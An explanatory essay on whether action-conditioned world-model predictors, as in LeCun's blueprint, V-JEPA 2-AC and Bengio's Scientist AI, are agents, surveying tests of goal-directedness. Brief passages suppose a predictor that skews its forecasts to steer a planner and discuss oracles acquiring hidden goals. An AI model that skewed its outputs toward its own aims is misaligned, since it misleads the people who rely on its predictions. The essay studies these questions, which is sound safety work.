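# Whether an Action-Conditioned Predictor Is Itself an Agent

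## What is an action-conditioned predictor, and what else does an agent contain?

An action-conditioned predictor is a machine-learning model that takes a description of a situation and a possible action, and outputs the situation that would probably follow. Engineers put such models inside robots and other systems that plan. A separate program gets a prediction for each candidate action and picks the action with the best predicted result. The complete system is an agent in the everyday sense, since it takes actions that serve a goal. Is the predictor by itself also an agent, or could training turn it into one?

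Two prominent research programmes depend on whether a predictor is itself an agent. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both build on a learned model of how the world works, usually called a world model. LeCun wants agents to plan with this model, while Bengio wants to make it the core of a system without goals. If a predictor can acquire goals through its training, Bengio's system may have goals, and LeCun's agents may contain goals that their designers didn't specify.

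### The predictor and its training

A state, written s, describes the environment at one moment. For a cart on a rail the state might be a single number, the cart's position. For a robot with a camera it might be the several hundred thousand numbers that a neural network computes from an image. An action, a, is anything the system can do at that moment, such as moving the cart one place to the right. The predictor is a function f of both:

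s′ = f(s, a)

Here s′ is the expected state one step later. Feeding the output back in gives a longer forecast, called a rollout. For example, f(f(s, a₁), a₂) is the expected state after a₁ and then a₂. An error in the first step carries over into the second, so rollouts tend to become less reliable as they get longer.

Training requires a record of what happened when somebody, or some machine, acted. The record consists of N triples (sᵢ, aᵢ, s′ᵢ), each holding a state, the action taken in it and the state that came next. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the predictor's parameters θ to reduce the average error:

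L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f_θ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢ‖²

Designs differ in how they measure the error, and many predictors output probabilities for several possible next states instead of a single one. In all of them, the loss does not depend on whether s′ᵢ was a good state to end up in, so a recording of a robot dropping a cup can be as useful for training as one of a robot setting it down safely. The predictor takes the action as an input and does not select it.

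Besides a predictor, a system that acts needs a goal and a way to choose actions. The goal comes from a cost module, a function C that assigns each state a number, low for the states the system's designers want and high for the rest. A planner proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the predictor, adds up the costs of the predicted states and keeps the sequence with the lowest total cost. Some agents have a policy instead of a planner, a function a = A(s) that maps the current state straight to an action without comparing alternatives.

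### LeCun's 2022 architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) combines these parts into a blueprint for an autonomous agent with six modules. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described it as a position paper and said that almost all of its ideas had appeared before in some form. Meta AI had previewed the same six modules four months earlier in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022).

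In LeCun's design, a perception module first turns raw sensor readings x into an estimate of the current state, s[0] = Enc(x). The world model, which is the predictor, then fills in facts about the present that the sensors missed and predicts future states, either as they would unfold by themselves or as they would follow from a proposed series of actions. Because the world is only partly predictable, the world model can also take a latent variable as input, which represents what the present state doesn't determine. When a car approaches a fork in the road, for example, one value of the variable corresponds to a left turn and another to a right turn, and the model can predict a future for each.

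The cost module expresses what the agent is after. It outputs a single number, which LeCun calls energy and glosses as the agent's level of discomfort, and it has a fixed part and a trainable part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC, the intrinsic cost, is a weighted sum of simpler terms that engineers write by hand. For a robot, the terms might register dangerous heat, an overloaded joint or a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms that make it "feel good" to stand up, to explore or to be near people. He insists that training must not change the intrinsic cost, since the agent's behaviour could otherwise collapse or drift in a bad direction.

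TC is the critic, a network trained to estimate future intrinsic cost. It learns from stored episodes. Given a past state s_τ, it predicts the intrinsic cost that the agent incurred some time δ later, and training reduces the gap ‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖². *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on LeCun's proposal, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people. Like the world model, the critic learns by prediction, but it predicts a future cost rather than a future state, and its output helps define the agent's goal. So a module can learn by reducing prediction error and still affect which outcomes the agent pursues, depending on what it predicts and how the rest of the system uses its predictions.

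Three modules remain. The actor produces the actions and contains both a policy and a planner. The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs, which the critic uses as training data. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for example by setting the weights of the terms in the cost, so that the agent can concentrate on one subgoal at a time. It also adjusts the world model, because the task determines which aspects of the world are worth predicting. So even in LeCun's proposed design, the predictor depends partly on what the agent is trying to do. Meta AI's preview listed how to build and train a configurator among the open questions.

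LeCun gives this agent two ways of acting, which he compares to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. In Mode-1, the agent reacts without using the predictor to choose an action. Perception provides s[0], the policy computes a[0] = A(s[0]), and the agent sends that action to its motors. The predictor can still run alongside the policy, predicting s[1] and then using the next observation to correct itself.

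Mode-2 is planning by search. Perception estimates the current state and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would result, s[1] to s[T], and the cost module adds up their costs:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then looks for a sequence with a lower total cost, repeating the cycle of proposing, predicting and scoring until it settles on a low-cost sequence. The agent sends only the first action, or the first few, to its motors. It then observes the new state, stores the states and costs in memory, and plans again. Control engineers have used this scheme, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost from data.

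The actor can find the lower-cost sequence in several ways, such as trying many candidates or using calculus. Every module in the design is differentiable, so the system can compute how a small change in an action would change the final cost, then adjust the action to reduce that cost. This gradient passes backwards through the world model to the action. LeCun mentions both learning and planning among its uses, which leaves open whether it may also change the predictor's weights.

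Planning is slow, and LeCun's agent has only one world-model engine, which can serve only one demanding task at a time. The blueprint therefore lets the agent train its policy to match the good actions its planner has worked out for many states. The agent can then handle those situations in Mode-1, without planning.

### A worked example

A cart stands at position 0 on a line. It has two steps, and in each of them it can move by −1, 0 or +1. The predictor is s′ = s + a, which in this case is exactly right. The cost is the squared distance from position 2, C(s) = (s − 2)². Three options in each of two steps make nine sequences:

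| Moves | Predicted positions | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1, −2 | 9, 16 | 25 |
| −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 9, 9 | 18 |
| −1, +1 | −1, 0 | 9, 4 | 13 |
| 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 4, 9 | 13 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| 0, +1 | 0, 1 | 4, 1 | 5 |
| +1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 4 | 5 |
| +1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| +1, +1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The planner chooses the last row. Perception supplies the starting position, the actor supplies the column of moves, the predictor computes the positions, and the cost module computes the costs. The actor then compares the totals and sends the first move, +1, to the wheels. From position 1, a new search returns +1 and then 0, which brings the cart to position 2 and keeps it there.

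If the designers move the target to −2, the costs change and the lowest-cost row becomes −1, −1. The predicted positions don't change, because the target doesn't appear in s′ = s + a. Now suppose the target is 2 again, but the predictor has learned the wrong rule, s′ = s − a. The planner picks −1, −1 because the predicted end point of that sequence is 2. The real cart rolls left, and every new search sends it further left. So a bad predictor can ruin the outcome even though it has no aim of its own.

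The cart could also be driven by a policy that moves it right if its position is below 2, moves it left if its position is above 2, and otherwise keeps it still. The cart would behave just as it did under the planner with the correct predictor, but there would be no cost module to edit. The target would be part of the policy. If the policy were a large neural network, the target would be spread across the weights and would not appear in any line of code. This is roughly what happens when LeCun's agent compiles its plans into habits. A trained network may therefore have goals even if nobody installed a cost module in it.

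### V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot that plans with a predictor

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, built a working version of much of this design at Meta, which they describe in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's term for a model that predicts an abstract representation of a scene instead of its pixels. The representation is meant to keep predictable features, such as the path of a moving object, and leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field.

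Training had two stages. In the first, the team hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The video included no record of actions. This stage produced an encoder with about a billion parameters, which turns an image into a grid of numbers, z. The team then froze the encoder's weights.

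In the second stage, the team trained the action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on top of the first-stage model. This separate network of about 300 million parameters learned from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. The clips had no rewards, task descriptions or labels for success or failure, and they included failed attempts. Each clip was four seconds long and contributed 16 frames. For each frame, the team had seven numbers giving the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it was open. They defined the action as the change in those numbers from one frame to the next.

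The main part of the training loss is the formula for recorded triples in a slightly different dress. The predictor P receives the actions, gripper states and encoded frames up to time k, and the loss is the distance between its output and the encoding of the frame that actually came next:

‖P(actions, gripper states and frames up to k) − z_{k+1}‖₁

The small 1 means the distance is a sum of absolute differences, whereas the earlier formula squared them. A second term applies the same comparison to a two-step rollout, which trains the predictor to work from its own output.

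To give the robot a goal, the experimenters showed it a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turned the photograph into a grid of numbers z_g, and the cost of a series of actions was the distance between the predicted end state and that grid:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁

The predictor's inputs are the actions, the current gripper state s_k and the current image z_k. The goal z_g is used only afterwards, in the subtraction. This is the same arrangement as in the cart example, except that the goal is a photograph instead of the number 2 and only the final state counts.

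Trying every possible action, as with the cart, is impossible when an action consists of seven continuous numbers. The robot used the cross-entropy method instead. The program draws several hundred random actions from a bell curve, uses the predictor to compute the result of each, and keeps the few with the lowest cost. It then moves and narrows the bell curve to fit those few and draws again. After ten rounds, the centre of the curve is the chosen action. In the timed trials, this took 16 seconds per action, with 800 samples in each round and a look-ahead of one step. The arm carried out the action, the camera took a new picture, and the search began again.

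Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations. Octo also receives a goal image but outputs actions directly, so it is a policy in the terms used here.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
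| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In another comparison, the team kept the search method but replaced the predictor with Cosmos, a video-generating model they had also trained on the robot data. With Cosmos, the arm reached its target in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. The comparison is not entirely even, because Cosmos used only a tenth of the samples and still took four minutes per action. The swap still shows how far engineers can treat the predictor as a replaceable part.

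People still supplied the goals for the pick-and-place tasks as three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. LeCun's blueprint assigns the job of setting such goals to the configurator, but V-JEPA 2-AC has neither a configurator nor a critic. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Longer plans remained difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. The cart, with three possible moves at each step, would have 59,049 sequences over ten steps.

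LeCun has since left Meta to pursue world models at a start-up, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference that July. The company's description of its plans stays close to the 2022 blueprint. AMI Labs says it is developing models that predict in an abstract representation space, and that action-conditioned world models let "agentic systems" foresee the consequences of their actions and plan sequences of them, "subject to safety guardrails". It lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among the intended uses, and promises controllable and safe systems. These are aims, and the description gives no results. They do make clear that AMI's product is to be an agent, with the predictor as one component.

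### Description and choice

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, draws a standard distinction between the world model, which is descriptive, and the planner, which is normative. The world model approximates how states change under actions, and the planner uses those approximations to choose actions that serve an objective. The policy, the reward and the search procedure all use the world model's predictions, but in the survey's notation none of them is part of the world model.

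Chu and colleagues separate the world model from the planner for practical reasons. When a system fails, its engineers need to know whether it predicted wrongly or pursued the wrong objective, because the cart with the faulty rule needs a different repair from the cart with the misplaced target. Separation also lets many planners use the same model. Some world models have no planner at all. The survey's example is a weather emulator, which can simulate the atmosphere many steps ahead but makes no decisions.

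The boundary between world model and policy is less clear in some systems than in others. Many systems train the two together, including the Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from futures they predict themselves. Chu and colleagues hold that the two roles stay distinct even then. They also include inverse dynamics as a possible component of a basic world model. An inverse dynamics function takes two successive states and returns the action that leads from one to the other. Given the present state and a desired next state, it returns an action for getting there. The desired state still has to come from outside the function, but once it is supplied, the function comes close to choosing an action.

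The distinction also describes only what each module is for. That is enough for the cart, where the whole predictor is the rule s′ = s + a, which plainly contains no target. It is not enough for a network of 300 million parameters. Nobody wrote the function that such a network computes. An optimisation algorithm found it by reducing an error, so the network could still contain something other than description, even though its job is to describe. To find out whether a predictor of that size has a goal, one would first have to know what it means for something that only outputs predictions to have a goal.

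## What would make the predictor itself count as an agent?

People who call a predictor an agent may mean any of three things. The first is that it represents agents. For example, the predictor in a self-driving car has to forecast what pedestrians will do, and it will forecast better if it has learned that they usually want to cross the road. The second is that it is part of an agent, as in LeCun's design. The third is that it has goals of its own.

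The only dispute is over whether the predictor has goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. They expect it to model people, because modelling an agent doesn't require being one. A biologist, for example, can predict where a fox will hunt without sharing its goal of catching prey. Being part of an agent doesn't show that a predictor has goals either. A taxi driver may need a road map to reach the airport, but the goal of getting there belongs to the driver and not the map.

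A predictor with its own goals would have a goal-directed disposition, which is a tendency to produce whichever outputs bring about a certain outcome, and to change them if other outputs would bring it about instead. Suppose the cart's predictor gave whichever positions, true or false, would make the planner roll the cart to the right. Getting the cart to the right would then be a goal of the predictor, whatever target the planner had. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for this disposition or something close to it, which don't always give the same result.

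### Belief, desire and the three pillars

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change the basket, whereas the detective should change his list. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list, which should match the world, and a desire is like the shopping list, which the world should be made to match. Michael Smith, another philosopher, later described the difference in terms of dispositions. A belief tends to disappear when its holder sees that it is false, while a desire tends to persist and move its holder to act.

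During training, a predictor's output is like the detective's list, because the optimisation algorithm changes the forecast when it differs from the next observation. The cost module is more like the shopping list, because the planner changes the move when the predicted position differs from the target. A policy does not separate these two roles. The cart's rule "if below 2, go right" both registers where the cart is and directs what it does next.

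Direction of fit is harder to apply to a predictor with frozen weights, since nothing corrects its mistakes any more. The cart's faulty predictor, s′ = s − a, would stay wrong. Calling its outputs belief-like requires looking at how it learned or asking what would happen if training resumed. Direction of fit is also harder to apply when a forecast can influence the event it predicts, because the two can come to match through a change in either one.

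LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, uses a broader definition. Scientific theories describe what is and don't prescribe what ought to be, and Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, take this as their model for a safe predictor. They rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
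- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, through learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence, few affordances and hardly any goal-directedness. V-JEPA 2-AC by itself can only output a grid of numbers. When a planner is attached, it uses those numbers in choosing where to move a robot arm, so the predictor's affordances grow although its weights don't change. A policy network that drives a robot has motor control as an affordance from the start, and if it learned from reward, its designers also gave it outcomes to favour.

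Goal-directedness is the hard criterion to score. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier trained in the standard way, on the log likelihood of its observations, has no goal, but that a classifier does have a preference if its designers artificially put double weight on one class. Suppose an event happens half the time and the training loss counts each occurrence twice. The forecast with the lowest loss is then two-thirds instead of one-half. The slant is fixed, so the classifier would still output two-thirds if its forecasts had no effect on the event, or even if they made the event less likely. It therefore has a preference in LawZero's sense without having a goal-directed disposition.

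### Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people may treat something as an agent when this helps them predict it. Taking this approach, which he called the intentional stance, means working out what a thing will do from the beliefs and desires it would have if it were rational. Physics works better for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola.

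Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this choice of explanation into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, and compares two families of explanation. Device explanations map inputs straight to outputs. Agent explanations name a goal and suppose that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

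P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

where M_g is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged together, give to the observed outputs, and M_d is the same for the device explanations.

They tried this on a triangle in a small maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent on a run where it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. That balloon was hard to reach, and a goal was still the better explanation.

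Under this test a thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is more clearly an agent. It plays well even without looking ahead, and Orseau and colleagues point out that describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

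The rule s′ = s + a describes the cart's predictor so briefly that attributing a goal to it adds nothing. The weights of a 300-million-parameter network are a very long description, but if the network is accurate, an observer can still summarise it as "it outputs what would happen next". Rephrasing this as "it wants to be right" adds no predictions. A goal concerning the world would explain the outputs better only if they departed from the truth in a pattern that an observer could predict from the goal, for instance if the predictor exaggerated the danger of every route past a certain door.

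MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but produce a score instead of a probability. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. For one decision d in a situation s, the supposed pursuer of U chooses with probability

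π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from option d, and β sets the pursuer's competence. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. If the system has n options and actually behaves according to π, its score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The maximum over β allows for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms.

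Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2. The average log probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β may be negative and consistent avoidance isn't random either. The cart's policy always picks the best of three moves, so it gets the maximum for three options, log 3 or about 1.10.

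MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect. A predictor whose outputs nobody uses therefore scores zero for every outcome in the outside world. With a planner attached, the score depends on which outcome one measures. Suppose a predictor must say whether the command +1 will roll a cart right or left, and the true answer is always "right". A coin toss puts the planner's target on the right or left, and the predictor's input includes the target's side. The planner uses the answer to choose the command that should bring the cart to the target. A truthful predictor scores 0.69 for "the cart reaches the planner's target" and 0 for "the cart ends up on the right". If the predictor instead always names the target's side, the planner always sends +1, the cart always rolls right, and the two scores are reversed.

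If the target were always on the right, the two predictors would give identical answers and score 0.69 on both counts. Distinguishing a predictor that serves the planner from one that steers it therefore requires varying the planner's goal. Another theorem in the paper shows that if a set of variables screens off a system's decisions from a distant outcome, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. A predictor affects the world only through the planner's actions, so any steering towards a distant event should already show up in those actions, taken together with the starting state. A high score there wouldn't prove that the predictor was aiming at anything further off.

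The score's main weakness is that someone has to choose the variables. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The score may also be misleadingly low if a system aims at something nobody thought to measure.

### Agency as adaptation

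*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly does not meet this definition. It blocks the water as well as any valve, but it isn't trying to, and it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does.

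Kenton and colleagues' example is also a mouse, this time on ice between two squares. It goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gets the mouse the cheese in 70% of trials. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this, heading right works in only 30% of trials, and the mouse will switch to heading left. To check that it switches because of what its choice achieves, they also cut the link between the choice and where the mouse ends up. If the mouse was choosing a direction to get the cheese, the cheese's location should then stop affecting its choice. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm repeats such interventions on every variable in a model to find which ones are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

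A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a frozen policy generally fails, while the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

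By the same standard, a frozen predictor is not an agent. A planner that uses a frozen predictor is a mixed case, because it finds new moves if engineers change the target but not if they rewire the wheels. If the predictor keeps learning, the planner adapts to both changes.

A predictor that is still learning can count as an agent. *Discovering Agents* analyses a common reinforcement-learning design in which a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic is an action-conditioned predictor, except that it predicts rewards instead of states. The paper's algorithm identifies both the actor and the critic as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where Y is that prediction and R is the reward that follows, so its goal is accuracy.

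Two components can together steer the world even though neither has that goal on its own. The actor and the critic, for example, together try to influence the state of the world and the reward. The actor responds only to the critic's ratings, and the critic responds to how the world works only to make its ratings accurate. The incentive to control the state appears in a coarser diagram that treats the two as one system.

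### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Frozen predictor | Predictor with a planner | Frozen policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of fit | Belief-like, judging by its training | Belief-like predictor, desire-like cost module | Both at once |
| Three pillars | Few affordances, little goal-directedness, possibly high intelligence | More affordances, and a goal from the cost module | Affordances, plus a goal if it learned from reward |
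| Agent or device? | Device or borderline | Agent | Agent, if it is skilled |
| MEG score | Zero for outcomes it can't affect | High for the planner's target | High for whatever it reliably achieves |
| Causal adaptation | Not an agent | Adapts to new targets, and to new dynamics if the predictor keeps learning | Not an agent, though its training process is |

The clearest disagreement is over the policy network. AlphaGo's network is an agent if agency means that a goal explains the behaviour, but not if it means adapting when actions have new consequences, because a frozen network would keep playing the same moves if someone changed the rules of Go. Neither verdict is a mistake, since the goal is useful for forecasting the network's next move, while the causal test is needed to find out how it would respond to altered rules.

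They also differ on whether accuracy counts as a goal. Under the causal test, it is a goal of the critic, and a perfect predictor would get the maximum MEG score for a utility function that rewards correct forecasts. LawZero doesn't count it as a goal, because being accurate doesn't involve favouring one outcome over another. LawZero's usage is more helpful for the dispute about predictors, since nobody worries about a system that only reports correctly where a cart will roll. But it assumes that the predictor's output doesn't affect the facts. If a forecast can change the event, several forecasts might each come true if given, and accuracy alone no longer determines which one the predictor gives.

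Some researchers doubt that any test can settle whether a system is an agent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise the intentional stance as implying that there is roughly no observer-independent truth about this. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether agents can be separated from non-agents even in principle, since the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

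Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They note that the same behaviour may fit a mouse that wants cheese, a mouse that wants this particular piece of cheese and a mouse that wants to end its hunger. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random wandering looks the same as a search for black holes. They also argue that a goal needn't be wholly inside the system that has it. For example, a mouse may reliably find cheese while looking only for something yellow.

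These are good reasons not to expect a complete list of a network's goals, but they are weaker objections to comparing two specific hypotheses. Engineers can change how a planner uses a predictor's output, without changing the facts being predicted, and see whether the predictions change. The result is the same whether or not they call the predictor an agent, but the problem of choosing variables remains, because the result depends on which changes they think to try.

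### The chess-move objection

Bengio and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness by contrasting a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with an ordinary classifier, which has no such preference. Raymond Douglas, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of a post on the online forum LessWrong announcing their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that he could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that if someone then played the top-rated move each turn, the classifier would be a chess player. The only change would be that people called its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". Douglas made the same argument about language models. One can describe any of them as merely predicting the next word, so being able to describe a system as a non-agent tells us very little about whether it is an agent.

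Douglas also doubted that a powerful generator of hypotheses would lack persistent goals. Such a system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and any mismatch between its world model and reality could act like a persistent goal, even if the system had no hidden aims. He agreed that Bengio's proposals push away from agency, but thought the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and non-agents.

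A reply in the same discussion argued that the difference lies in training. Some systems' outputs have been selected for the outcomes they cause. At one extreme is a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. At the other is a system whose training signal depends directly on its outputs, not on their effects. A predictor that learns from recorded triples belongs at the second extreme. The reply also pointed out that a dangerous agent has to vary its outputs with how people will respond, because it needs different outputs to reach the same outcome. A truthful oracle, a system that only answers questions, gives the same answer however people use it.

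Suppose a classifier rates chess moves, and its owner switches from playing the top-rated move each turn to playing the lowest-rated one. The ratings stay the same and the owner loses. A system that aimed to win would have reversed its ratings so that the owner kept playing good moves. So the player is the classifier together with the rule "play the top-rated move", and relabelling the classifier's outputs doesn't give it a goal of its own.

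But a frozen policy network that learned chess by playing for reward would fail in the same way. If someone rigged the board to turn each of its moves into a bad one, the network would not adapt and would lose. Distinguishing it from the classifier requires looking at how each was trained. If the board had been rigged during training, the policy would have learned to compensate, because training kept whatever won games, whereas the classifier would have learned the same ratings, provided that its labels came from a fixed file. Appealing to causal history therefore means applying Kenton and colleagues' causal test to the training process instead of the finished network. LawZero's requirement of consequence-invariant training is meant to guarantee a history like the classifier's, in which no predictor gains an advantage from what its predictions would cause.

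The chess classifier is still an awkward case for the reply, because someone had to label which moves were good, perhaps by running a strong chess engine whose ratings were selected for winning. The reply conceded that training a model on the outputs of a system from the outcome-driven extreme can create an agent, but called such cases unrepresentative. Douglas's classifier may well be one of them. A predictor that learned only which position follows from each move would not be, since winning plays no part in its labels.

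Another participant objected that people want to use an oracle's answers very directly, for example by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing it. An oracle trained only for truth could then exert a lot of pressure on the world, even if its answers don't depend on what people do with them. But this worry is about the combined system of the oracle and its users, and it leaves open whether the oracle itself has goals.

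Safety depends on a network's current disposition, and its training history is evidence about that disposition. Two networks could in principle have identical weights even if one learned from fixed labels and the other by playing for reward. They would do the same thing in every future situation, so neither would be more dangerous. Training history is weaker evidence when the labels came from agents, or when many different networks would have fitted the training data equally well.

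## How much must be added to turn the predictor into an agent?

An engineer who already has an accurate action-conditioned predictor can build an agent with very little extra code. The usual addition is the kind of search that moved the cart and the V-JEPA 2-AC robot arm:

choose a₁, …, a_T to minimise C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t)

The engineer leaves the predictor f unchanged and adds only the cost function C and the search loop, which takes about ten lines of code for the cart. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the same step in chemistry. Given a model that predicts how a compound will behave, a chemist can specify a desired property and use an optimisation procedure to work backwards to the interventions that produce it.

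The loop is short to write but can take a great deal of computation to run. LeCun recalls that Newell and Simon built their "General Problem Solver" in the 1950s on the idea that any problem can be treated as a search with a test for success. He says they didn't realise that most interesting searches are intractable. The rules of chess determine exactly which position follows each move, yet programmers needed decades to write a search that could beat the best human players. LeCun says that because the tree of possibilities in chess and Go grows exponentially, the search needs one component to propose promising moves and another to evaluate them. So for hard problems, the addition to the predictor may include other trained networks, and a good predictor doesn't guarantee a capable agent.

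### Conditioning on success

An engineer can also do without the loop if the model covers actions as well as states, so that it gives the probability p(a | s) of each action in each situation. Let O be a variable that equals 1 if things turn out well. Bayes' rule then gives

p(a | s, O = 1) = p(O = 1 | s, a) · p(a | s) / p(O = 1 | s)

This approach is called planning as inference. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) sets out its standard form, in which the program treats success as already observed and infers which course of events led to it. The first factor on the right combines the predictor with a definition of success, and the second is how common each action is to begin with.

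Suppose all nine of the cart's move sequences start out equally likely, and the chance of success is e^(−total cost). The sequence +1, +1 has a total cost of 1, and +1, 0 has a total cost of 2. Conditioning on success gives them probabilities of 71% and 26%, and the first move is +1 with a probability of about 99%. The cart goes right, as it did under the planner, but someone still had to supply the goal by defining success.

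Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a single network to do this directly. They used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and trained it on recorded episodes from Atari games and simulated robots. Each recording lists states, actions and the return, which is the total reward still to come. The network learns to predict the next action from the rest:

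p(a_t | R_t, s₁, …, s_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

During training, R_t is the return that the player went on to get. Afterwards, the user enters a desired return, and the network outputs the action that would probably come next in an episode with that return. This method matched or beat the best methods of the time that learned from recordings without a world model. The goal is this single number, and if the user enters a low one, the network outputs the moves a poor player would probably make. Later versions replace the number with a desired future state or an example of the task, according to the survey of this work in *DT-JEPA* (2026).

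Unlike the cart's predictor, a Decision Transformer outputs actions. Its training data includes somebody's choices, whereas s′ = s + a describes only consequences. A Decision Transformer also has trouble joining pieces of different recordings, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the central limitation of the method. For example, if one recording shows the cart going from 0 to 1 and back, and another shows it going from 1 to 2, a search with s′ = s + a finds the route from 0 to 2. A network that has learned which actions accompany which returns may not find it, because no recording shows the whole route.

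Chance causes another problem, because conditioning on success picks out the actions of everyone who succeeded, including those who were merely lucky. Imagine recordings in which steady workers always earn 50, and people who buy lottery tickets usually earn nothing but occasionally earn 100. Asked for a return of 100, the network will buy a ticket, because everybody in the recordings who earned 100 had bought one. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku, 2024) shows that the kinds of inference people had used for planning are adequate only in environments with little randomness.

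### What happens when the cost changes

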